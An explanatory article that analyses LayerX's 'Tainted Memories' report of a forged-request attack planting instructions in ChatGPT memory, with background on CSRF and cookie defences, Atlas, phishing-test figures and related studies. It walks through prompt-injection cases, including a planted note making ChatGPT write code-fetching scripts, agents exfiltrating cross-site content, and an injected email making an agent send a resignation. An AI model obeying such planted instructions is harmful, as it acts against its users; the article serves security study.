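# "Tainted Memories": LayerX's report of a forged-request attack on ChatGPT's memory, October 2025

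## ChatGPT memory, the Atlas browser and forged requests

"Tainted Memories" is an attack on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT that the browser-security company LayerX reported on 27 October 2025. LayerX said a malicious web page could write lasting instructions into the ChatGPT memory of a visitor who was logged in. It said the risk was greatest for users of Atlas, the browser OpenAI had released six days earlier. The attack uses cross-site request forgery, an old web technique, to change the notes a chatbot keeps about its user, which are a fairly new target.

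### ChatGPT memory

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. If ChatGPT knows a returning user's name, that is because OpenAI's software has put the name back in front of the model as text. OpenAI announced a test of a feature that does this on 13 February 2024, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), for a small portion of free and paying users. By September of that year Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users all had it. (OpenAI's later history of the feature, *Dreaming* (2026), puts the launch in April 2024, presumably because it doesn't count the test.)

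The notes in ChatGPT's memory are short and mostly mundane. In OpenAI's examples, one user owns a neighborhood coffee shop, another has a toddler who loves jellyfish, and a third wants meeting notes with headlines, bullets and a summary of action items at the end. The third note is more a standing instruction to ChatGPT than a fact about the user. Memory is partly meant to store such instructions, which matters a good deal for what an attacker could do with it.

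ChatGPT saves a note to memory when the user asks it to remember something, or when it picks up a detail without being asked. In the original system, which OpenAI calls saved memories, it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip in July. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined how this worked in 2024, in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*. He found that the model stored notes with a tool named "bio", and that he could trigger it without special syntax by asking ChatGPT in plain English to remember that he liked cookies.

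Rehberger also asked ChatGPT for its system prompt, the text that OpenAI places before a conversation and hides from the user, and got back a version with the stored notes in a section at the end. This suggests that when a new chat starts, OpenAI's servers look up the account's notes and add them to the system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first question. A model can recite its own prompt incorrectly, but *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes a related OpenAI feature in much the same way, with relevant information from past conversations that "may be added to new ones".

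OpenAI added the related feature, chat history, in April 2025. The programmer Simon Willison, drawing on a later investigation by Rehberger, wrote in May 2025 that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and inserts it into the context of every new one. Details can drop out of this summary when ChatGPT updates it, whereas a saved memory stays until the user deletes it.

Both belong to the account, and OpenAI's servers supply them wherever the user logs in. A note that ChatGPT stores during a chat on a home laptop will therefore carry over to chats in a different browser on an office computer, and clearing the browser's cookies will not delete it.

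Users can view the notes through the memory controls in ChatGPT's personalization settings, where they can also delete one or all of them or switch the feature off. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers and tell it to forget something. Since September 2024, ChatGPT has shown a "Memory updated" notice that leads to the full list when it stores something. The notice only helps users who are looking at the conversation where it appears.

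The controls are also a little less thorough than they sound. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not delete a saved memory that came from it, so users have to delete both to remove the information. Turning off saved memories does not delete existing ones. Since a redesign in June 2026, many users see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers instead of an itemized list, and the summary can leave things out. Users can also choose a temporary chat mode, which neither creates nor updates memories.

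### Atlas and its browser memories

OpenAI launched Atlas on macOS on 21 October 2025, and later set its shutdown for 9 August 2026. It built the browser on Chromium, the open-source code that also underlies Google Chrome, and added ChatGPT throughout. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), new users first signed in to ChatGPT and imported bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. Atlas then ordinarily kept them logged in to ChatGPT while they visited other sites, but signed them out while they used an incognito window.

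A sidebar let the user ask ChatGPT questions about the open page or have it summarize the page. ChatGPT could also draft text in a form on the page. These features required ChatGPT to read the page, but the user could hide a particular site from it with a toggle in the address bar.

In agent mode, which OpenAI offered as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, ChatGPT could open tabs, click and type for the user. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party gives ChatGPT a recipe, and it finds a grocery store, adds the ingredients to a cart and orders them to the house. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, use saved passwords, or read or write ChatGPT memories. By that description, an attacker could not access a user's memories by hijacking the agent, but a forged request does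 not need an agent.

Atlas had a second store, called browser memories, whose name is easily confused with ChatGPT memory. It held details from the pages a user visited, such as that the user was planning a trip to Big Sur or regularly looked at two particular tea shops. OpenAI's servers summarized the pages, filtered out sensitive data such as bank account numbers, and used the summaries to update the browser memories. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls that browser memories and ChatGPT memories "are separate and controlled independently". Deleting browsing history removed the associated browser memories but did not affect ChatGPT memory.

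It is harder to tell how many people had browser memories switched on, because the same guide describes them as opt-in, while OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* describes them as on by default for new users. Browser memories were not fully separate from ChatGPT memory, because they took a user's saved memories into account. In December 2025, after LayerX's report, OpenAI also added a right-click option that copied text from a web page into ChatGPT memory. LayerX's claim concerns ChatGPT memory, which exists with or without Atlas.

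### Cross-site request forgery

A website needs some way to recognize a person who logged in a minute ago, since each click reaches its server as a new request. The usual answer is a session cookie, a small file that identifies the user and that the browser attaches to requests by itself. Cross-site request forgery, or CSRF, exploits the words "by itself". The standard illustration is a bank transfer, and MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, works through one:

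1. A customer logs in to her bank. The bank's server gives her browser a session cookie, which the browser sends back with later requests to the bank.
2. To make a genuine transfer, she enters a recipient and an amount in a form. Her browser sends these along with the cookie, and the server recognizes her and moves the money.
3. Later, while still logged in, she opens a page that an attacker controls. It contains a hidden form addressed to the bank, with the attacker as recipient and the amount already entered, and a script that submits the form as soon as the page loads.
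4. Her browser sends the form and attaches her cookie, because the request is going to the bank.
5. The server finds a valid cookie and pays the attacker.

The attacker doesn't steal a password or see the cookie. They don't need to see the bank's reply either, because they only want to change something on the server, and that has already happened. The attack LayerX described is broadly the same, except that the forged request saves a note to ChatGPT's memory instead of transferring money.

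According to MDN, a forged-request attack works only if the site changes something in response to a web request, the site relies on cookies alone to check who sent the request, and an attacker can predict everything the request must contain. Each of the usual defences removes one of the last two conditions.

One-time tokens prevent an attacker from predicting everything a valid request must contain. The bank puts a random value into the page that carries its transfer form, and refuses any transfer that arrives without that value. An attacker's page can send a form to the bank, but it can't learn the value because the browser blocks it from reading the bank's pages. The weakness is that developers have to find every address on their site that changes something, and any they miss is still open to forgery.

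Another defence acts on the cookie. A site can label a cookie with a SameSite setting, which tells the browser whether to send it when the request comes from a different site. There are three values, and they differ as follows:

| What the other site causes | Strict | Lax | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user follows a link | no cookie | cookie sent | cookie sent |
| A hidden form submits data (a POST request) | no cookie | no cookie | cookie sent |
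| The page loads an image or script in the background | no cookie | no cookie | cookie sent |

Strict is the safest value, but it is irritating because anyone who follows a link from another site appears logged out on arrival. Lax is the compromise. Under the rule in the Internet-Draft *cookie-incrementalism* (2022), the browser leaves a Lax cookie out of a cross-site request unless the request uses a "safe" method and opens in a top-level browsing context. Safe methods by convention only fetch something, and the main one is GET, which ordinary links use. "Top-level" means that the whole tab goes to the new address. Following a link meets both conditions, so the browser sends the cookie. It leaves the cookie out when the hidden form in the bank example is submitted, because the form uses POST, the method for submitting data. It also leaves the cookie out when loading a background image, which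 uses GET but doesn't take the tab to a new address.

Lax's protection depends on the convention that GET requests change nothing. If a site takes an action when a logged-in user opens a certain address, Lax gives no protection, and an attacker can trigger the action with a link even though the hidden form would fail.

According to PortSwigger's security reference *Bypassing SameSite cookie restrictions*, Chrome has treated cookies as Lax since 2021 when a site specifies no setting, whereas other major browsers default to None. Atlas is built on Chromium, so it presumably does the same as Chrome. In Chrome and Atlas, then, the five steps above will usually fail even against a bank that has taken no precautions. They can still succeed if the site has chosen None. PortSwigger notes that some sites did this for all their cookies, including sensitive ones, when Chrome's change broke their features.

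The remaining defence is to use a bearer token instead of cookies. A bearer token is a login credential that the page's own code has to add to each request, normally in a header (a labelled line sent before the request's content). The attacker's page can't access the token, and the browser won't add it automatically as it would a cookie.

Another obstacle is that before a browser sends a cross-site request with a custom header, it checks whether the receiving server accepts such requests, and drops the request if the server doesn't. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, an Internet Engineering Task Force best-practice document by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, recommends requiring a custom header for this reason in applications that use cookie sessions. This advice concerns custom headers in general and not bearer tokens, but the browser applies the same check to a header that carries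 a token.

A large web application may well use both kinds of credential, such as a cookie to load the page and a bearer token for what the page does afterwards. Whether a forged request against a logged-in user succeeds then depends on which credential the server requires at the address the request targets.

### Prompt injection

Planting a note in memory can work as an attack because language models don't reliably treat notes purely as information. In a prompt injection attack, text from an outsider ends up in a model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. He says the problem arises because models predict the next piece of text from all the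 text so far, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix it. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in the week Atlas came out (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). Stored notes are especially hard to handle because they reach the model alongside OpenAI's own instructions, and ChatGPT is supposed to act on notes about how the user wants things done. The model can't reliably tell whether an attacker wrote a note, and may keep following it in new chats until the user finds and deletes it.

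## What LayerX reported and what it showed

LayerX, which sells browser security software, published a post on 27 October 2025 describing an attack it said it had carried out and illustrating the result. It said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI and was withholding the technical details so that attackers couldn't copy the method. This is normal for a fresh vulnerability, but it also prevents others from repeating the attack, so most of the claims rest on the word of a company that gains when people worry about browsers. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, said as part of the announcement that businesses "need to treat browsers as critical infrastructure" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025)).

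### The five steps

LayerX describes the attack like this:

1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT, so the browser holds "an authentication cookie or token".
2. The user clicks a malicious link and lands on a web page that the attacker is using.
3. The page makes the browser send a forged request that takes advantage of the existing login.
4. The request puts hidden instructions into the user's ChatGPT memory without the user knowing.
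5. The next time the user asks ChatGPT something, the instructions take effect.

The first two steps are ordinary, since many people stay logged in to ChatGPT and most people click a bad link sooner or later. The fifth step follows fairly directly from how memory works. Rehberger and the security company Tenable both found the user's memories in ChatGPT's system prompt, so a planted note would reach the model.

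It is less certain that the model then obeys the note. LayerX compares memory to a person's subconscious and writes that ChatGPT "will be compelled to execute these instructions". That claim is too strong even by LayerX's own account of its tests.

The third and fourth steps are the new part of the attack, and LayerX explains them least. Michelle Levy, its head of security research, described them to The Hacker News as "chaining a standard CSRF to a memory write". She said the danger was that the instructions survive across devices, sessions and browsers. This is a reasonable point, since a forged bank transfer, by contrast, moves money only once.

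### The coding demonstration

In LayerX's example, a developer is "vibe coding", which means describing to ChatGPT what a program should do and letting it write the code. The developer asks for a script, and because of the instructions in memory, ChatGPT writes one that also fetches code from a server the developer doesn't know about. (The server's name doesn't end in a real internet domain, so it was presumably a test machine.) LayerX adds that such a script could try to run the fetched code with elevated privileges, meaning rights over the computer that ordinary programs don't have.

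LayerX concedes that users may see a mild warning in some cases and that ChatGPT might block the attempt in others. The script in the demonstration also came with a warning, which LayerX describes as "a sidenote that is easy to miss".

Levy's statement to The Hacker News had fewer caveats than the post. She said that in LayerX's tests, once the memory was tainted, normal prompts could trigger code fetches, privilege escalations or data theft "without tripping meaningful safeguards". The two are compatible if a warning that users tend to overlook isn't a meaningful safeguard. But The Hacker News didn't mention the warnings or the blocked attempts, so its readers could easily have concluded that there were none.

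LayerX doesn't say how many times it tried the attack, how many attempts ChatGPT blocked or which model it used, so the script could be a typical result or the best of many.

The written demonstration also starts late in the attack. It shows what ChatGPT did once the instructions were in memory, but a tester could have put them there by asking ChatGPT to remember them. It is therefore evidence for the fifth step, but very little evidence for the third and fourth. LayerX also made a video demonstration, which accompanies Hackread's *'ChatGPT Tainted Memories' Exploit Enables Command Injection in Atlas Browser*, but a video cannot replace a method that other researchers can try themselves.

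### Remote code execution and account takeover

LayerX says the tainted memories "can execute remote code". Remote code execution means that an attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, in the most serious cases without any action by the victim. In the demonstration, ChatGPT writes a script that fetches the attacker's code only after the user saves and runs it. The result could be just as bad, but the attack is closer to tricking someone into installing a malicious program. The Hacker News describes the last step as "leading to code execution" and doesn't mention that the user has to run the script.

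Someone who is vibe coding may readily run the script, because the point of vibe coding is to avoid going through the code line by line. If ChatGPT were connected to a tool that ran code on the user's computer, the user wouldn't have to run the script themselves. Judging by the limits in OpenAI's release notes, agent mode in Atlas couldn't do this, and LayerX didn't demonstrate the attack with any other agent.

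The claim about account takeover is less well supported. LayerX says the attacker could gain control of the user's account, browser and connected systems, and SC Media repeated this as "code execution and account takeover", but the coding example doesn't show an account being taken over. A forged request lets an attacker do something through a victim's account, but it doesn't reveal the password or session cookie, so the attacker still can't log in. A malicious script could perhaps steal the cookie once the user had run it, but that's true of malicious programs in general, and LayerX didn't show it happening.

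Mohan Pedhapati and a colleague who goes by sudi, both of the security company Hacktron, have shown what taking over an account involves by exploiting a different flaw in Atlas. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas* describes how they could watch every address the browser opened, including addresses that contained temporary login codes. They captured a code for GitHub, a site where programmers store their work, and could use it to get into the victim's repositories.

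### Whether it was an Atlas flaw

LayerX opens its post by announcing "the first vulnerability impacting OpenAI's new ChatGPT Atlas browser", but the next paragraph says the vulnerability affects ChatGPT users on any browser. The second statement fits the mechanism much better, because ChatGPT memory belongs to the account and the forged request goes to ChatGPT whichever browser sends it. LayerX singles out Atlas because it keeps users logged in by default and blocked few phishing pages in LayerX's tests. Those traits would leave Atlas users more exposed to the attack, but they don't mean the flaw is in Atlas.

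Much of the coverage nonetheless presented the flaw as specific to Atlas. The Hacker News called it an Atlas exploit in its headline, and Babu (2025), in *Security Experts Warn of Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, listed it among the browser's flaws. Underhill (2025) also named Atlas in the headline, *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, but explained in the article that users of every browser were affected. Someone who read only the headlines might have gone back to Chrome and felt safe, although LayerX reported that the attack worked there too, and any note already planted in ChatGPT's memory would still be in the user's account.

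The word "first" is also hard to defend. On 23 October, four days before LayerX's post, Nolan reported that users had already demonstrated prompt injections against Atlas. In one, a web page had buttons with hidden copy commands. When ChatGPT's agent navigated the page, it could overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link without detecting the change. If the user later pasted the link into the browser, it could open a phishing site that stole their passwords and login codes.

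The security company NeuralTrust showed another weakness in Atlas, which an attacker could exploit with a slightly malformed web address. ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI's Atlas* explains that if a user pasted the string into the address bar, the browser failed to recognize it as an address and treated all of it as a prompt from the user. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) lists press coverage of malformed addresses in Atlas from 27 October, the day LayerX published.

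LayerX may have meant that this was the first conventional software vulnerability in Atlas, since prompt injection is a general weakness of language models. But if the flaw was in ChatGPT, it is odd to call it the first vulnerability in Atlas.

### How the request was authorized

The largest gap in LayerX's account is between the third step and the fourth. Before OpenAI's server changes anything in a user's account, the request has to carry proof that the user is logged in. LayerX says the browser automatically includes the victim's credentials, and gives "cookies, auth headers" as examples.

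This is right about cookies and about the old kind of header used in HTTP Basic authentication, where the browser remembers a username and password and resends them automatically. It is generally wrong about bearer tokens, because the page's own code has to add those.

ChatGPT's website does use tokens in headers, and LayerX itself published the evidence. LayerX's *How We Discovered A Campaign of 16 Malicious Extensions* describes browser add-ons that posed as ChatGPT tools and stole users' logins. The add-ons monitored the requests ChatGPT's page sent and copied the token from one with an authorization header. To do this, they had to run their own code inside ChatGPT's page, which a malicious site in another tab can't normally do.

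If OpenAI's server required that header before saving a memory, an ordinary forged request would fail. But the post on extensions doesn't specify which requests carried the header, and it came after the report on memory, so we can't tell from it what the server accepted in October 2025. The attack could have worked in at least two ways.

The more natural reading of LayerX's words is that the browser sends a forged request to the server. Underhill states this outright, writing that the browser sends "a forged request to ChatGPT's backend", but he doesn't say where the extra detail comes from. For this to work, OpenAI's server must have accepted a cookie alone as authentication at some address that could lead to a change in memory, and the browser must have sent that cookie with a request from another site. The request must also have been one that a plain web form can produce, which normally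 rules out custom headers and, as MDN notes, content labelled as JSON, a common data format for web applications.

All of this is plausible, since a large site can easily leave one address unprotected. Filippo Valsorda's guide *Cross-Site Request Forgery* describes the default cookie protection in browsers as ineffective, partly because some browsers have not applied it for the first two minutes after a site sets a cookie. The address wouldn't have to store notes directly. ChatGPT saves notes during conversations, so a forged chat message asking it to remember something might be enough. LayerX says attackers can use forged requests to "query" an AI system, which would be consistent with this method.

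**A prefilled-prompt link.** The malicious page could instead send the browser to a ChatGPT address containing a prompt that asks ChatGPT to remember an instruction. ChatGPT's real page would load, and if it submitted the prompt on arrival, its code would add any token the server required. The browser would also send a Lax cookie, as it does when a user follows a link. Tenable found that ChatGPT accepted links of this kind. But the user would probably see ChatGPT open with a strange prompt, and perhaps a "Memory updated" notice, which doesn't fit well with Levy's statement that an attacker can plant the instructions "invisibly".

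In its published text, LayerX doesn't specify whether the attack used an unprotected address or a prefilled link. It lists a link as one way to send a forged request but never mentions prefilled prompts, so the prefilled link is an inference from how ChatGPT works. The answer would affect how OpenAI could fix the problem. Stricter request checks on the server could protect the address, but they wouldn't stop ChatGPT's own page from submitting a prompt that arrived in a link.

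LayerX left a lot of room for guessing, as some of the retellings show. According to Hackread, the attacker hides instructions in content that Atlas reads, and ChatGPT then takes them into its memory or task list. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hackread also quotes LayerX as saying that the attack works in any browser. NopalCyber's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI ChatGPT Atlas Allows Persistent Memory Injection* (2025), a security company's advisory, treated LayerX's forged request and NeuralTrust's address-bar trick as one vulnerability. It also recommended installing OpenAI's latest security patches, without naming one that fixed the problem.

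### CVE number, reproduction and victims

The flaw LayerX reported doesn't appear to have a CVE number, the public catalogue identifier that security researchers use to track vulnerabilities. Intruder's *ChatGPT vulnerabilities*, an index of these numbers, lists two entries, but neither matches the flaw. One concerns how ChatGPT displayed a type of image file, and the other concerns a piece of third-party code.

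This is only weak evidence against LayerX. OpenAI assigns the numbers for its own products, and it wrote in a policy published on 20 November 2025 that it generally won't do so for "server-side issues". An unprotected address on ChatGPT's servers would be such an issue. The policy also excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks, so a model following a planted note probably wouldn't qualify either.

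The flaw that Pedhapati and sudi found does have a CVE number. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that Atlas gave pages on OpenAI's own sites access to privileged browser controls, and that an attacker could reach those controls through a bug in OpenAI's forum. Users had to install a new version of Atlas to get the fix, which puts the flaw within OpenAI's policy. OpenAI rated the flaw as medium severity and, according to Pedhapati and sudi, paid a $5,000 bounty. The two published the steps of the attack, along with several ideas that hadn't worked, so other researchers can check their account in a way they can't check LayerX's.

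Nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction of Tainted Memories, and there is no publicly known victim. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the attack, *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser Exploit Lets Attackers Plant Persistent Hidden Commands* (2025), but it is a copy of the Hacker News article and identifies no one who was attacked.

The lack of known victims is also weak evidence, because outsiders have had little to search for. NopalCyber listed no indicators of compromise, the traces a security team looks for in its records after an attack. Without knowing what the forged request looked like, a company couldn't pick it out of its network logs. A user could still have found a planted note by reading their saved memories, but would have needed a reason to look.

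## How exposed Atlas users were, and what OpenAI did

LayerX said its attack was more dangerous for Atlas users because the browser stopped very few malicious pages and kept users logged in to ChatGPT. LayerX published measurements only for the first claim.

### The phishing test

LayerX tried 103 pages from real attacks in Atlas, many of them phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. Atlas let 97 through and stopped six. LayerX compared this with its results for other browsers, of which Dia, Comet and Genspark are AI browsers like Atlas:

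| Browser | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 53% | 47% |
| Chrome | 47% | 53% |
| Dia | 46% | 54% |
| Comet | 7% | 93% |
| Genspark | 7% | 93% |
| Atlas | 5.8% | 94.2% |

LayerX concluded from these figures that Atlas users were "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing than users of Chrome or Edge. It doesn't explain how it arrived at 90%, and there are two obvious ways to do the calculation.

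One way to measure vulnerability is to count the malicious pages that get through, which is what "more vulnerable" normally suggests. Atlas let through 2.0 times as many as Edge (94.2 / 47) and 1.8 times as many as Chrome (94.2 / 53), which makes its users 100% more vulnerable than Edge users and 78% more vulnerable than Chrome users.

The other is to compare how many pages each browser stopped. Atlas stopped 89% fewer than Edge, since (53 − 5.8) / 53 = 0.89, and 88% fewer than Chrome. This fits "up to 90%" better. The same method also matches an earlier LayerX post, which described Comet and Genspark as up to 85% more vulnerable than Chrome, since (47 − 7) / 47 = 0.85. So LayerX probably calculated how much less Atlas blocked and reported that as how much more vulnerable its users were.

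The percentage drop in pages stopped can be very different from the percentage rise in pages let through. If one browser stops 10% of malicious pages and another stops 1%, the second stops 90% fewer but lets through only 10% more. Here the two percentages are fairly close, so the headline figure isn't badly misleading, but "roughly twice as many malicious pages got through" would have been clearer.

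Atlas's score of six pages out of 103 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 12%, so the test can't show whether Atlas was any worse than Comet. The gap between Atlas and Chrome or Edge is much too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the comparison was fair. In its earlier test, LayerX used the 100 phishing attacks most recently reported on sites that collect them, such as OpenPhish and PhishTank. LayerX calls the Atlas test "the same test" but doesn't say whether it used the same pages or ran Chrome and Edge again. The timing could matter, because a browser that relies on a list of known bad addresses will do better once new ones have been added. LayerX itself attributed the small differences between Dia and Chrome to timing gaps of this kind.

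LayerX also hasn't published the 103 pages, and it had a product to sell. The earlier post advertises a 98% detection rate for LayerX's own browser add-on, and LayerX announced that it was the first company of its kind to support the newly launched Atlas. The numbers may still be right, but nobody can now repeat the test on a supported version of Atlas.

A plausible explanation for Atlas's low score is that it didn't check addresses against Safe Browsing, Google's list of known malicious sites. Chrome uses the list, and other browsers built on Chromium can too. Dia evidently did, since it agreed with Chrome on 97% of pages. Comet and Genspark apparently didn't. The few pages they blocked had faulty security certificates, which a browser can detect without the list. Atlas's score is about what one would expect if it worked the same way, though LayerX doesn't report which kind of block it saw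 in Atlas.

An attacker using the Tainted Memories method could set up a new page that isn't on any blocklist. In LayerX's earlier test, none of the browsers stopped a previously unknown phishing link. The attack page also wouldn't need to imitate a bank or ask for a password, so people might be slower to report it. Atlas users were perhaps twice as exposed to known pages, but they may have been no more exposed than users of other browsers to a new one.

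### Staying logged in

A forged request against ChatGPT works only if the user is logged in to ChatGPT in that browser. Atlas users nearly always were, while Chrome users might not have been.

Many Chrome users are also logged in to ChatGPT, but LayerX doesn't say how many. If, for illustration, 80% of the people who use ChatGPT in Chrome were logged in at any given time, Atlas's default login could raise the share of users open to attack by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%. If the share were only 40%, the default could multiply it by 2.5. LayerX is right that the default increases exposure, but the size of the increase is unknown.

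The default would have made the most difference to people who kept ChatGPT separate from their everyday browsing. Someone who used ChatGPT only in its phone app could click on malicious links in Chrome without exposing their ChatGPT memory to this attack. If they switched to Atlas, they lost that separation unless they opened the links in an incognito window.

Atlas was also six days old and ran only on Macs when LayerX published its report. Almost everyone the attack could have reached was using a different browser, even if each Atlas user faced several times the usual risk.

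### The University of Washington study

Besides LayerX's phishing test, a study by two computer scientists at the University of Washington gives evidence that Atlas was a risky browser. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested Atlas and six other browsers with AI assistants in late January and early February 2026. Their work is independent of LayerX, although gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of it.

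Roesner and Kohlbrenner looked at the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one site's page from reading or changing another's. In the bank example, it keeps the attacker's page from learning the bank's one-time token. They wanted to know whether an AI agent, which can often see whatever the user sees, would carry information from one site to another. They didn't test phishing filters or try to reproduce LayerX's attack.

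To find out, they built test pages about an invented person called Alice. One page stated that Alice liked cats and contained a frame from a different site stating that she liked horses. They asked each assistant which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the assistant had read the other site's content. They ran the tests by hand and recorded a behaviour if they saw it once. When an assistant didn't do as they asked, they tried at least three times in new chats. The results therefore show what the assistants could do, but not how often they would do it.

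Assistants in four of the seven browsers read the other site's frame: Atlas (only in agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not.

Atlas was the only browser on which the researchers completed a data theft. Their page instructed the agent to include the embedded frame in its summary and type the summary into a form that automatically submitted to the attacker's server. The theft also worked in reverse, so a malicious advert could have taken content from the surrounding page.

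In a separate test, the researchers asked the agents to follow whatever instructions a page contained. Atlas's agent complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. This is a mild form of prompt injection, since the user more or less invites it, and the researchers stress that a more sophisticated attempt might have worked on the other three.

In their online summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give their strongest warning about Claude for Chrome, not Atlas, because Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside web pages.

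The study's result on memory is more limited than its result on data theft. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could all draw on past chats when the user moved to a different site. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had collected from earlier conversations and pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that if one of those pages had been malicious and had falsely included monkeys, the assistants might have listed them too. They didn't test this, so they showed only that the conditions for memory poisoning existed.

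In their more worrying example, a fake bank site lists a false phone number. An assistant might recognize the site as phishing at the time, but repeat the number weeks later, when it could no longer identify its source. Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different sites, "likely because they were revising and compressing their memory".

In this scenario the assistant has to read the malicious page. In LayerX's attack the browser sends a forged request, and the assistant needn't read anything. The study supports the broad view that Atlas was a risky browser, especially in agent mode, but it doesn't confirm that a forged request could write to ChatGPT's memory.

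All the assistants the researchers tested required the user to log in to an account, so Atlas's default login wasn't unusual among AI browsers. But a login to Claude or Gemini doesn't expose ChatGPT memory.

According to the University of Washington, there isn't yet a clear way to solve these problems without losing some of the browsers' capabilities. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Adding a mechanism to enforce the policy in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, eliminated violations on the paper's own benchmark. The browser ran about 2% to 6% slower and did its tasks about as well as before. Even a perfect version of the mechanism wouldn't stop ordinary forged requests, because the same-origin policy doesn't prevent one site from sending requests to another.

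Roesner and Kohlbrenner sent their findings to OpenAI more than 60 days before publication. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI discussed the dangers of Atlas before LayerX published its report. On 22 October 2025, the day after the launch, its security chief Dane Stuckey described the company's precautions in a post on X. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes much of the post. Stuckey promised systems to quickly detect and block attack campaigns. He also described a "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's credentials, and a "Watch Mode", in which it paused if the user moved away from a sensitive site. When Willison tried Watch Mode on GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

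These precautions were mostly about the agent. Logged-out mode might have stopped a forged request if the agent had opened the malicious page, because the agent wouldn't have used the existing ChatGPT cookie. But in LayerX's account, the user clicks the link rather than the agent.

The launch rule that agent mode could not read or write ChatGPT memories would not have stopped the attack either, since a forged request doesn't need the agent. If the attack used a prefilled-prompt link, an ordinary ChatGPT conversation would write the note, again without the agent. The rule might still have limited the damage. If the agent really couldn't read memories, a planted note could affect the user's ordinary chats but not what the agent did on other websites.

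OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to LayerX's report. iTnews' *Researchers find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's Atlas agentic browser* follows LayerX's findings with Stuckey's remark that prompt injection is unsolved, which could easily be mistaken for a reply, but he made it five days before LayerX published. Neither The Hacker News nor ITPro includes a comment from the company. What OpenAI told LayerX privately is unknown. A later LayerX survey of AI browsers describes the memory attack again and repeats the phishing figures, but doesn't mention a fix.

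OpenAI's release notes don't settle the matter either. They list 16 new builds of Atlas between 28 October 2025 and 10 March 2026, and none of the entries mentions a fix for this flaw or new protection against phishing. Three entries list only bug fixes. The first build, released the day after LayerX's post, gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. That would help against the clipboard attack users had demonstrated the week before, although OpenAI doesn't link the two in the notes.

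There are two reasons not to read much into the missing entry. ChatGPT memory is on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have fixed the flaw there without changing Atlas. The notes also leave out at least one security change OpenAI made to Atlas. In December the company announced that it had given all Atlas users a version of the agent that better resisted prompt injection, but under the agent heading, that month's release notes list only a bug with conversation titles.

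OpenAI's 22 December announcement, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), describes how the company trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model wrote a malicious instruction, tested it in a simulator, and used the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it before trying again. OpenAI rewarded the model when its attacks succeeded, then trained the agent to ignore them.

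One of these attacks used an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its hidden instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

This was serious work on an important problem, but it doesn't address LayerX's attack. In OpenAI's example, the agent reads hostile text while doing a task and obeys it immediately. In LayerX's, a forged request puts the text into memory, and ChatGPT later reads it as one of the user's own notes. OpenAI's post doesn't mention ChatGPT memory, and it distinguishes prompt injection from "traditional web security risks", which include cross-site request forgery. Training the agent to distrust emails wouldn't stop OpenAI's servers from accepting a forged request. It might make a model slightly less likely to obey a planted note, but OpenAI published no test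 of that.

According to LayerX, OpenAI did fix a different Atlas flaw, which LayerX made public in June 2026. LayerX had used a rigged puzzle to get the browser's agent to hand over login details.

The following month OpenAI announced that it would retire Atlas, with a target date of 9 August 2026. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company gave product reasons. OpenAI was combining ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and Atlas in a single desktop app. James Sun of OpenAI said the company had drawn on what it learned from people who tried Atlas. The app has its own browser, which can log in to accounts and download files, and agents can use another browser on OpenAI's servers. LayerX tested neither browser, so its phishing results don't apply to them.

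Atlas no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. ChatGPT's memory is separate from the browser, so retiring Atlas didn't clear it. Any note an attacker planted through Atlas in October 2025 could have remained in the user's account after the retirement, unless the user or OpenAI had removed it.

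## Evidence that planted memories work

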